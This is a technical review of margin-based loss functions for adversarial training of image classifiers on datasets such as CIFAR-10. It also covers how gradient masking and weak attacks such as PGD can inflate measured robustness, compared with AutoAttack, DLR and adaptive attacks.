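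If a picture's logit margin stays positive under the worst attack within the budget ε, its input margin must be larger than ε. Increasing the logit margin further need not increase the input margin, because scaling up all the logits doesn't move the decision boundary. Scaling up can therefore lower a loss on attacked pictures, but only for those the classifier still gets right under attack. If the attack causes a misclassification, the logit margin is negative and scaling up makes it more negative.

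According to Ding and colleagues, adversarial training raises a lower bound on a picture's input margin when that margin is larger than the training budget. When the margin is smaller than the budget, training raises only an upper bound, which doesn't ensure that the margin itself grows.

### Changing the loss at a fixed budget

MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, attacks every picture in a batch with projected gradient descent. It then applies a loss called boosted cross-entropy to each attacked picture x′:

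boosted CE = −log p_y(x′) − log [ 1 − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′) ]

The second term of boosted cross-entropy penalises the runner-up's probability. In the earlier ten-class example, cross-entropy was 0.693 on both pictures because the correct class had a probability of 0.5 on each. Boosted cross-entropy is 1.29 on the picture with one strong rival and 0.75 on the picture with nine weak ones. If the logits could move independently, the extra term would nearly double how much a gradient step widens the gap on the first picture, from 0.95 to 1.81 times the step size. On the second picture, it would raise this only from 0.56 to 0.58.

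MART also penalises any difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and the attacked picture. It multiplies this penalty by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean picture, so the penalty matters most for pictures that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

MAIL, from 2021, keeps ordinary cross-entropy but changes how much each picture counts. After the attack, it calculates the correct class's lead in probability over the runner-up, PM, and gives the picture a weight of

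w = 1 / [ 1 + exp(γ(PM − β)) ]

where γ and β are settings. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. With γ = 5 and β = 0, the picture with one strong rival gets a weight of 0.44 before rescaling and the picture with nine weak rivals gets 0.10. The direction of each picture's gradient stays the same.

Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, found that MAIL and similar methods, which emphasise difficult pictures, were less robust than plain adversarial training when tested with AutoAttack, although most of them appeared more robust under projected gradient descent alone. To find out why, they plotted the logit margins of attacked training pictures. With plain adversarial training, the pictures fell into two groups, one with margins near zero and the other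 with much larger margins. With the methods that emphasise difficult pictures, there was only one group, near zero. These methods had reduced the margins of the easy pictures without increasing those of the difficult ones.

The alternative that Kanai and colleagues propose, SOVR, uses a different loss for the difficult pictures instead of a larger weight. This one-versus-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

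OVR = log [ 1 + exp(−z_y) ] + Σ over j ≠ y of log [ 1 + exp(z_j) ]

For the daylight photograph, with logits of 3, 2 and −1, the OVR loss is 2.49 and cross-entropy is 0.33. Gradient descent on cross-entropy would raise the cat logit by 0.28 and lower the dog logit by 0.27, in units of the step size. With OVR, it would raise the cat logit by only 0.05 but lower the dog logit by 0.88, so the gap would grow 1.7 times as fast. Unlike cross-entropy, OVR depends on the absolute size of the logits. Lowering all three by 1 reduces the OVR loss to 1.57, even though the softmax probabilities don't change.

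Kanai and colleagues prove that if the logits start at zero and can move freely, OVR eventually produces a logit margin twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever weight either loss has. Under cross-entropy, the margin grows roughly like the logarithm of training time, so multiplying the weight by ten adds only about 2.3 to the margin in the long run. Under OVR, the correct logit rises at that logarithmic rate and each rival logit falls at the same rate. At the end of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured OVR margin was 1.87 times the cross-entropy margin.

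Doubling every logit would also double the margin, so this result alone is weak evidence of robustness. Kanai and colleagues therefore counted the pictures whose logit margin was small enough, relative to the gradients of the logits, for an attack at 8/255 to threaten them. SOVR had fewer such pictures than plain adversarial training, and most of the reweighting methods had more. The count is an estimate, because the gradients describe only the point where they are measured. Still, methods with many threatened test pictures also did badly under AutoAttack.

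SOVR attacks each batch with ten steps of projected gradient descent and sorts the attacked pictures by logit margin. It applies OVR, multiplied by a constant, to those with the smallest margins and cross-entropy to the rest. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, applying OVR to 40% of the pictures gave the highest robust accuracy. Larger shares kept increasing the average logit margin on training pictures, but robustness carried over less well to test pictures, and robust accuracy on them fell.

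The table gives averages over three CIFAR-10 training runs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The WideResNet is much larger than the ResNet-18.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.6% | 48.0% | 85.6% | 51.9% |
| MART | 78.3% | 46.9% | 81.5% | 50.4% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% | 82.2% | 43.3% |
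| TRADES | 82.5% | 48.8% | 84.2% | 52.9% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4% | 85.0% | 53.1% |

MART did slightly better than plain adversarial training on two other datasets, scoring 46.9% against 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 23.9% against 23.7% on CIFAR-100. SOVR scored higher than both methods, with 48.5% on SVHN and 24.3% on CIFAR-100.

Kanai and colleagues also combined SOVR with other improvements. In a method that perturbs the network's weights during training, replacing cross-entropy with SOVR raised robust accuracy from 55.0% to 56.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.8% to 86.9%. With a million computer-generated training images, the same change raised robust accuracy from 59.3% to 60.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 88.1%. SOVR therefore adds about one to one and a half points of robust accuracy. The generated images seem to add about seven points, judging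 by plain adversarial training with and without them, though the two networks had slightly different designs.

### Moving the boundary away from each picture

The large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues tries to increase the input margin without running an attack. For each picture and each rival class, it uses the earlier estimate of the distance to the boundary and penalises any distance below a target γ:

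loss = max over j ≠ y of max [ 0, γ − (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖ ]

Another version sums the penalties instead of taking the largest. For ImageNet, Elsayed and colleagues considered only the highest-scoring wrong class to save time. They also applied the same penalty to distances measured in the network's hidden layers, and added a small cross-entropy term to make training easier.

Differentiating the full fraction would require second derivatives, so training treats the denominator as a constant during each update and recalculates it for the next. Each update therefore raises the logit margin at the clean picture, by more when the gradient is small, but does not directly shrink the gradient. This means the scaling problem could return, although Elsayed and colleagues found little difference in accuracy on MNIST when they included the second derivatives. With their loss, the average estimated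 distance on CIFAR-10 test pictures was about 100 in their units, compared with about 70 with cross-entropy.

The tests used the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On ImageNet, under the single-step attack with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255), the large-margin network had 44% accuracy and the cross-entropy network had 33%, while both had about 78% accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, one large-margin network did better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under attacks of this kind, and another came close. Large-margin training took 20% to 60% longer than training with cross-entropy.

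MMA training, the method of Ding and colleagues, searches for the boundary instead of estimating its distance from the gradient at the picture. Writing d(x) for the input margin, it minimises

Σ over correctly classified pictures of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ over misclassified pictures of cross-entropy

where d_max is the largest input margin that the loss rewards. The difficulty is that d(x) is the result of a search, so it is not obvious how to adjust the network's parameters to increase it.

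Ding and colleagues prove that raising the logit margin at the boundary point nearest a picture is enough to move the boundary away from the picture. Suppose an update raises the margin at this attacked input from zero to 0.12. If the margin falls by 30.72 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, as in the daylight photograph, the attacker must now go a further 0.12/30.72, or about 1/255, to reach zero again.

In each training step, MMA applies cross-entropy to the pictures that the network misclassifies, without perturbing them. For each picture that the network classifies correctly, it searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. If this perturbation is shorter than d_max, MMA applies cross-entropy to the perturbed picture; otherwise, the picture adds nothing to the loss. The perturbation size therefore varies between pictures and changes as the network learns.

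Ding and colleagues found that the gradient of the exact logit margin was unstable because it jumps when a different class becomes the runner-up. They replaced the runner-up's logit with log Σ exp(z_j) over the wrong classes. This smooth margin reaches zero when the correct class has a probability of one half, so with ten classes the search can stop well before the prediction changes. The distance the search finds is a lower bound on the input margin, apart from any error in the search.

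MMA is designed for robustness averaged over many budgets, and Ding and colleagues report that it matched adversarial training with a carefully chosen budget. At 8/255 alone, it was much less robust in tests by Kanai and colleagues. A ResNet-18 trained with MMA had 37.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was higher (85.5% against 81.6%). The loss may explain part of the lower robustness. If d_max is at least 12/255, moving a boundary from 10/255 to 12/255 away from an input reduces the loss exactly as much as moving one from 7/255 to 9/255, but only the second change helps at a budget of 8/255.

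DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, puts more emphasis on small input margins. They observed that moving the boundary away from one picture can bring it closer to another, and argued that training should favour the most vulnerable pictures. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, give the margin term for a correctly classified picture with input margin R:

margin loss = (1/α)·exp(−αR) if R < γ, and 0 otherwise

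DyART starts with ordinary training, called burn-in, so that the network classifies most pictures correctly. It then finds the nearest boundary point of each correctly classified picture through repeated linear estimates, much as DeepFool does. Like MMA, it uses a smooth approximation of the boundary, but its approximation can be much closer to the real boundary. It calculates how the distance would change with the network's parameters, which includes dividing by the slope at the boundary, a step that MMA leaves out. It then updates the network to reduce cross-entropy plus λ times the margin loss.

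According to Brooks and colleagues, Xu and colleagues reported better results than plain adversarial training, MAIL and MMA. But Xu's group also used weight averaging and ten million computer-generated images, so the loss doesn't account for all of their best networks' robustness.

### Which parts of a margin method matter?

Brooks and colleagues tested the loss without generated images or weight averaging, training VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They started from a simplified large-margin loss, which used only the strongest rival and the input layer, and added parts of DyART. The table gives the version of each method that did best under APGD-CE with a budget of 8/255. APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, is an improved form of projected gradient descent that maximises cross-entropy.

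| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| With search for the boundary | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| With search for a smooth boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
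| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss help, that a more accurate distance does not necessarily help, and that an accurate gradient of the distance helps a lot. Their conclusions about burn-in and the exponential loss depend on results under APGD-CE. It is doubtful that either change made the network more robust, since the full AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all the simple versions to almost zero.

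The effect of the exponential loss is also hard to separate from that of λ. With DyART's settings of α = 3 and γ = 16/255, the loss pushes a picture at the target distance 83% as hard as one at the boundary, so it gives small margins little extra weight. The exponential loss brought no improvement at λ = 25. The increase to 49.3% came only at λ = 1,000, and Brooks and colleagues did not try the original loss at that value.

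The conclusion about the gradient is more convincing, because DyART was the only method to keep its accuracy under AutoAttack. But no version added the accurate gradient alone, so its effect might depend on the other parts of DyART. The gradient plausibly matters because DyART widens the gap at the boundary point, where a successful attack would end up, while the simple loss widens it at the clean picture. Brooks and colleagues did not include plain adversarial training, so we can't tell from their comparison whether DyART is better.

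### Uneven margins and the choice of pictures

Plain adversarial training uses the same budget for every picture but produces very different margins. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, then moved each training picture in the direction found by 50 steps of projected gradient descent. About 20% changed class within the budget, including about 5% that did so within a third of it. About half kept their class even at twice the budget. Some 14% never changed, however far they moved in that direction. (Some of these pictures may have a closer boundary in another direction, so the attack gives only an upper limit on their input margins.)

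The unevenness grew during training. Li and Spratling measured each picture's vulnerability as the amount by which the attack raised its loss. The average for the most vulnerable tenth of the pictures rose, while the average for the least vulnerable tenth fell below zero. They explain that training minimises the average loss, which can fall even if some pictures become more vulnerable, as long as others improve by more. For example, if an attack raises the loss of two pictures by 1.0 each, and training changes those increases to 1.4 and 0.2, the average increase falls to 0.8 although the first picture is more vulnerable than before.

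Li and Spratling tested whether this matters for new pictures by continuing training with an added penalty on the change in the logits under attack, applied only to the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. As they strengthened the penalty, vulnerability became more even across the training pictures and robust accuracy on test pictures rose under projected gradient descent, but clean accuracy fell. They therefore object to methods that use larger perturbations for pictures that are hard to attack, as MMA does up to d_max, because those pictures already have more margin than they need.

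Li and Spratling's result does not necessarily support MAIL, although both methods concentrate on vulnerable pictures. MAIL's weights add up to a fixed total, so giving more weight to vulnerable pictures leaves less for the rest. Li and Spratling's penalty, like SOVR, keeps the ordinary loss on the other pictures in place.

A more drastic way to concentrate on some pictures is to attack only those. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) describes a method that first calculates the logit margin m of every clean picture in a batch. It then draws a quarter of the pictures at random, with chances proportional to 1/|m|, and attacks them with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked pictures plus a multiple of the cross-entropy on the whole clean batch. During the first two passes through the data, all pictures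 are equally likely to be drawn because the margins are not yet reliable. After that, pictures that are badly wrong are less likely to be drawn, as are those that are safely right. For example, the daylight photograph, with a margin of 1.0, would be 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as the dusk photograph, with a margin of −2.5.

In 2026, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and got very different results. The first test used 40 steps of projected gradient descent and the second used 50, both at 8/255.

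| Pictures attacked in training | 2025 test, clean | 2025 test, attacked | 2026 test, clean | 2026 test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% | 73.9% | 36.1% |
| Random 25% (2025) or 20% (2026) | 71.3% | 30.2% | 71.4% | 32.0% |
| Same share, chosen by logit margin | 79.3% | 40.3% | 73.6% | 31.9% |

The 2026 figures are averages over three runs. In the 2026 test, using the margin to choose which pictures to attack was no better for robustness than choosing them at random. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the pictures attacked, choosing by margin did better than random choice (12.8% against 10.2%) but worse than attacking every picture (14.2%). On Tiny-ImageNet, it did worse than both. The attack in the 2025 test may also have been fairly weak, because a network with no adversarial training kept 11.6% accuracy under it, compared with 0% in the 2026 test.

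The time savings are also uncertain. Ye and colleagues cut training time by 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. In the 2026 test, using margins to choose which pictures to attack took 100 minutes, while attacking every picture took only 19. Calculating the margins should need just one extra run of the network per batch, so the slowdown probably comes from the implementation.

The 2026 paper argues that the logit margin is the wrong criterion because it ignores how fast the logits change nearby. Its method flips, crops or otherwise alters each picture and divides the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. Attacking only the 20% of pictures with the highest ratios took 16 minutes and gave 74.4% clean and 38.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than attacking all of them. It is less clear why this helps, because the paper's proof that the ratio reflects local sensitivity assumes that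 the altered picture stays close to the original. Flipping or cropping a photograph usually changes it far more than an attack at 8/255 does.

### A different goal for the attacker

Except for the methods that search for the boundary, most adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both the attacker and the trainer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is right for the trainer but wrong for the attacker.

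When a prediction is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2. The average cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. Training that lowers this bound far enough guarantees few errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any. If the attacker instead finds the true minimum of the logit margin within the budget, a negative value means the attack has found an error, and a positive value proves that none exists.

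Robey and colleagues give an example small enough to solve exactly. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a linear classifier gives three classes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. For the input (0, −1), the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the input by an ℓ2 distance of 0.8.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy adds 0.8 to x₂, which gives logits of 0.2, 0 and 0. Cross-entropy is 0.97, but the prediction is still correct. An attacker who minimises the logit margin adds 0.57 to both numbers, which gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier now wrongly predicts the third class, even though cross-entropy is only 0.92. Maximising cross-entropy doesn't find this error because the loss depends on all the rival classes. The successful attack raises one rival's logit but lowers the other's, which partly cancels the increase in cross-entropy.

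The BETA training method runs a separate attack for each wrong class, following the gradient that raises that class's logit relative to the correct one. It keeps the perturbation that gives the smallest logit margin and trains the network on the perturbed picture with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, this means nine attacks per picture instead of one.

With a ResNet-18 and ten attack steps in training, the best network saved during BETA training reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 44.5% robust accuracy under a ten-step version of BETA's own margin attack. The best network from plain adversarial training reached 83.7% and 43.6%. By the end of training, plain adversarial training had fallen to 40.2% robust accuracy, while BETA was still at 44.4%. Robey and colleagues attribute this late decline, known as robust overfitting, to the attacker's use of cross-entropy. But BETA also uses far more computation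 for its attacks, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that from the effect of the changed objective. If training is stopped at the right time, BETA's benefit is about one point of robust accuracy and 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

The margin objective helped more clearly when Robey and colleagues used it only to test networks that others had trained. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of their BETA attack gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time.

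## Could measured robustness gains be an artefact of weak attacks?

Robust accuracy counts the pictures on which an attack failed, either because the network is robust or because the attack missed a change that would have fooled it. One of the large-margin networks that Brooks and colleagues trained did well under APGD-CE but had almost no accuracy left under the full AutoAttack. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients steer attacks in unhelpful directions and make it look more robust than it is. Gains from losses that widen the gap are especially suspect, because these losses change the scores that most attacks use to calculate their direction.

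### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose the first of two classes is correct for an image, and one network gives the image logits of (2, 0) while another gives it (20, 0). The cross-entropy gradient on each logit equals the wrong class's probability in size. That is 0.119 for the first network and 0.000000002 for the second, about 58 million times smaller. Yet if the second network is the first with its logits multiplied by ten, both have the same decision boundary and the same true robust accuracy.

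In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not affect an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But the software usually stores numbers to about seven significant digits. At scores of (20, 0), the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so its part of the gradient becomes zero and only the rival's tiny part remains. When the gap is somewhat above 100, the rival's part also rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. With 16-bit numbers, this already happens at (20, 0).

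Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, so projected gradient descent had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective. Without this rescaling, an improved attack using the cross-entropy loss left the network with 79.7% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.3%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.2%.

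The risk of such an artefact depends on the training loss. An unbounded reward for the margin encourages gaps of 20 or 100, whereas a hinge loss with a target margin of 1 stops encouraging wider gaps once the margin reaches 1.

### When the gradient points the wrong way

An attacker can avoid saturation by maximising the rival class's logit minus the correct class's, which is the negative of the logit margin. The gradient of this difference has two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. If they point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the larger one can lead the attack away from the nearest error. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier whose input is a single number x. The input starts at 0, the attacker can move it by up to 2 either way, and class 1 is correct. The paper draws the logits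 as curves, but the numbers below are invented to match its description, with straight lines between the points.

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 (correct) | 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Logit of class 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class 2 minus class 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

At x = 0, moving right lowers the correct logit by 1.5 per unit and the rival's by 0.5. The rival's logit minus the correct one therefore rises by 1 per unit, and the attack moves right until it reaches +2, where the prediction is still correct. The error is at −2, and an attacker who only tried to raise the rival's logit would find it by moving left.

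An attack that uses cross-entropy also fails here, because with two classes cross-entropy rises and falls with the same difference. Random starting points would help, since a point drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 has a one in four chance of landing to the left of −1, and the attack succeeds from there.

For images, Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance over the pixels where the two parts of the gradient disagree. They add up the size of the net gradient over the pixels where the correct class's part is larger, do the same for those where the rival's part is larger, and divide the larger total by the smaller. Four defences had much higher ratios than plain adversarial training: sensible adversarial training, feature scattering, bilateral adversarial training and adversarial interpolation. Against all four, 20 attack steps that only raised the highest rival logit fooled the network more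 often than 20 steps on the full margin.

Their Margin Decomposition attack starts with one part of the gradient, alternating between the two parts with each restart, and then switches to the full margin. On six of 17 defences, it lowered measured robust accuracy by more than two points compared with the best single attack. They name label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance. An attack on the margin therefore cannot be assumed to test a margin loss reliably, although these results do not establish that gap-widening losses cause the imbalance.

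### A loss that ignores the scale, and the attacks around it

To deal with saturation, Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of zⱼ) / (z_highest − z_third)

DLR is minus the logit margin, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker maximises DLR, which is positive only when the prediction is wrong. For the daylight photograph, with logits of 3, 2 and −1, DLR is −1/4. Adding 5 to every logit gives 8, 7 and 4, and DLR is still −1/4 because both differences stay the same. Multiplying the original logits by ten gives 30, 20 and −10, and DLR is −10/40, which is again −1/4. Because these changes leave DLR the same at every input, they also leave its gradient with respect to the input the same.

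DLR needs at least three classes. A version aimed at a chosen wrong class t uses z_y − z_t as the numerator and subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, so it needs at least four classes.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two use APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes to square patches of the picture, keeping those that help, for up to 5,000 attempts. A picture counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all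 four attacks.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Five networks trained with the four methods that produce highly imbalanced gradients had reported robust accuracies of 57% to 69%, which AutoAttack reduced to between 27% and 37%. DLR also contains this difference of logits, so imbalanced gradients can weaken attacks that use it too. On these five networks, targeting nine classes separately lowered the measured accuracy by 7 to 12 points compared with untargeted DLR.

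Under these attacks, the robust accuracy of Ding and colleagues' MMA network fell from a reported 47.2% to 41.4%, so most of its measured robustness was real, at least against them. The results were much worse for a network trained with another loss and no adversarial examples.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss. Each class has a fixed centre in the space of the network's features, and training pulls each picture's features g(x) towards the centre μ_y of the correct class:

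MMC(x, y) = ½‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. The centres are vectors of equal length that point as far away from each other as possible. Pang and colleagues argued that cross-entropy scatters the features, and that packing them densely around the centres would give the network enough nearby examples to learn robustly.

This loss creates very large gaps, although it is not strictly a gap-widening loss because its formula has no term for rival classes. With ten classes and centres of length 10, the squared distance between any two centres is 222. If the logits are minus the squared distances to the centres, a picture exactly at its own class's centre has a logit of 0 for the correct class and −222 for every other class.

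Because ordinary attacks might fail on such a network, Pang and colleagues used attacks that pushed the features away from the correct centre or towards another one. At 8/255, a ResNet-32 kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted projected gradient descent, and a ResNet-110 kept 31.4%. Networks trained with cross-entropy had almost the same clean accuracy but kept only about 3% under attack. Pang and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. As they raised the number of random changes per estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. They took this fall towards the accuracy measured under the gradient attack as evidence against gradient masking.

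Croce and Hein then tested the ResNet-110, along with a ResNet-32 that combined the MMC loss with adversarial training.

| Test at 8/255 | MMC alone | MMC with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| Robust accuracy first reported | 31.4% | 55.0% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89.5% | 57.1% |
| Square Attack | 35.8% | 49.7% |
| FAB | 0.0% | 44.1% |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 0.0% | 43.5% |
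| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 43.5% |

The MMC loss alone gave no measurable robustness at this budget. The network trained with both MMC and adversarial training reached about the same robust accuracy as the larger adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 44.0% in the same tests. Pang and colleagues had reported a gain of only 1.1 points over adversarial training with cross-entropy (55.0% against 53.9%). Croce and Hein did not test that cross-entropy network, so it is unclear whether the gain was real.

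*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines why the standard attacks failed. The network's highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, far enough apart for the whole cross-entropy gradient to round to zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant cut the measured accuracy from 24% to 18%, so the vanishing gradient explained only part of the failure. Moving the features directly towards each wrong class's centre in turn cut accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

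The published version of Pang and colleagues' paper includes attacks adapted to the defence, although the later paper criticises the original evaluation for lacking them. Their targeted attack minimised the distance to a wrong centre, the same objective as the later attack, yet the classifier kept 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The most obvious difference is that the later attack tried every wrong class. Adapting an attack to a defence is therefore not enough if the search is too narrow.

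### The probabilistically compact loss

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, observed that adversarial examples usually end up in the class that was already the runner-up on the clean picture. Their probabilistically compact (PC) loss therefore widens the gaps between probabilities:

PC(x, y) = Σ over j ≠ y of max(0, p_j + ξ − p_y)

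The loss uses a target lead ξ of 0.995, which takes a logit margin of about 6 to meet with two classes. The logit constraint counteracts this by adding a penalty of 0.05 for each unit of logit margin on correctly classified pictures. With both terms, the loss for a two-class picture is lowest at a margin of about 3.6. That margin is too small for the gradient to round to zero, so if this loss causes gradient masking, saturation is probably not the main reason.

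Li and colleagues say that the constraint keeps small input changes from closing the gap. They argue that the margin's gradient is roughly the drop in margin under attack divided by the size of the perturbation. If the margin stays positive, the drop is smaller than the original margin, so a small margin implies a small gradient. But the margin stays positive only if the attack fails, so they are assuming the robustness they set out to explain. A vulnerable network can have a margin of 1 on the clean picture and −20 on the attacked one, so limiting the clean margin doesn't limit the gradient.

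A VGG-13 network trained on CIFAR-10 had 91.2% clean accuracy. Under 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), it kept 27.6% accuracy, compared with 0% for a network trained with cross-entropy. The reported gains on CIFAR-100 were even larger, and are shown here for a budget of 0.015. MIM is projected gradient descent with momentum.

| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | PC loss with logit constraints |
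|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.4% | 52.6% |
| MIM | 0.3% | 48.9% |
| SPSA, without gradients | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Gradient-based attacks are stronger against the cross-entropy network, as expected, because they have more information. Against the PC network, however, the gradient-free attack leaves less than half the accuracy that projected gradient descent does, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. Li and colleagues argue that their method passes this check, but they cite results on the smaller datasets, not on CIFAR-100. The cross-entropy network is also a poor baseline because its clean accuracy is low.

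Two other results also suggest that the attacks were too weak. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by minimising a margin loss, left 78.0% accuracy after 100 steps but 30.1% after 1,000. On CIFAR-10, increasing the perturbation budget from 0.04 to 0.2 lowered accuracy under MIM only from 34.3% to 32.4%. An attacker who can change every colour value by a fifth of its range should be able to lower accuracy much further.

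No published work appears to have re-evaluated this loss with AutoAttack or an attack designed for it, so its true robust accuracy is unknown. It is at most 22.1% in the CIFAR-100 test, and probably lower. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2019) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large logits and that Shafahi and colleagues also studied, made the attacker's search harder without making the network robust.

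### Newer attack losses

Recent work tries to reduce the compute that attacks need by combining losses. MOS-Attack (2025) optimises several losses at once. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and DLR for the main search. Its best version adds a few steps between these two stages that push each image away from its tenth-ranked class.

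On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 92.4% clean accuracy, APGD reduced accuracy to 70.3% with cross-entropy alone and 68.2% with DLR alone. The best combination, which used one loss after the other, reduced it to 67.4%. The targeted attack reached 67.3% but took seven times as long. Reversing the order of the losses gave 69.6%. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy alone overestimated robust accuracy by 5.3 points compared with the targeted attack, and the combination overestimated it by 0.1. All the networks in these tests were already robust. On a saturated network the initial cross-entropy gradient could be zero, so the combination might work less well on networks trained with gap-widening losses.

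Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks networks in the same order as robust accuracy only if it amounts to counting errors. Neither the margin loss nor DLR does, and in the worst case both, like cross-entropy, can rank a network with almost no robust accuracy above a perfectly robust one. These losses are still useful for finding adversarial examples, but the fair way to compare two networks is to count the pictures whose predicted class the attacks change, not to average the loss that the attacks reach.

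AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with a small convolutional network placed in front. Ensembles that chose at random among several such classifiers were nearly as accurate under AutoAttack as the best defences, but had almost no accuracy under attacks designed for these ensembles. An ensemble whose classifiers had also undergone adversarial training kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The paper nevertheless describes automatic tests as a useful baseline.

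### What to ask for before believing a gain

A sound evaluation uses attacks that do not all depend on the training loss or on cross-entropy. AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum, and the evaluation should report results for each of its four attacks, since large disagreements between them show where an attack is failing. An evaluation of a new loss should also include an attack on the values the network uses to predict, such as the distances to the centres in MMC. This attack should target every wrong class, with enough steps and restarts that adding more no longer lowers the accuracy.

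An evaluation should include at least one attack that works without gradients. Croce and Hein tested a network whose activation function makes its outputs jump, which leaves the gradients almost useless. The gradient-based attack FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%, and to 8.0% with twice as many attempts and ten restarts. A gradient-free attack that does better than the gradient attacks is a clear warning that they are too weak. Doing worse proves little, since Square Attack left the MMC network with 35.8% accuracy, close to the original claim, when the true figure was zero.

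The evaluation should also raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on a balanced test with ten classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget and 57% at 0.031. The paper's attack removed a numerically unstable calculation and used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy, which cut accuracy at 0.031 to below 5%.

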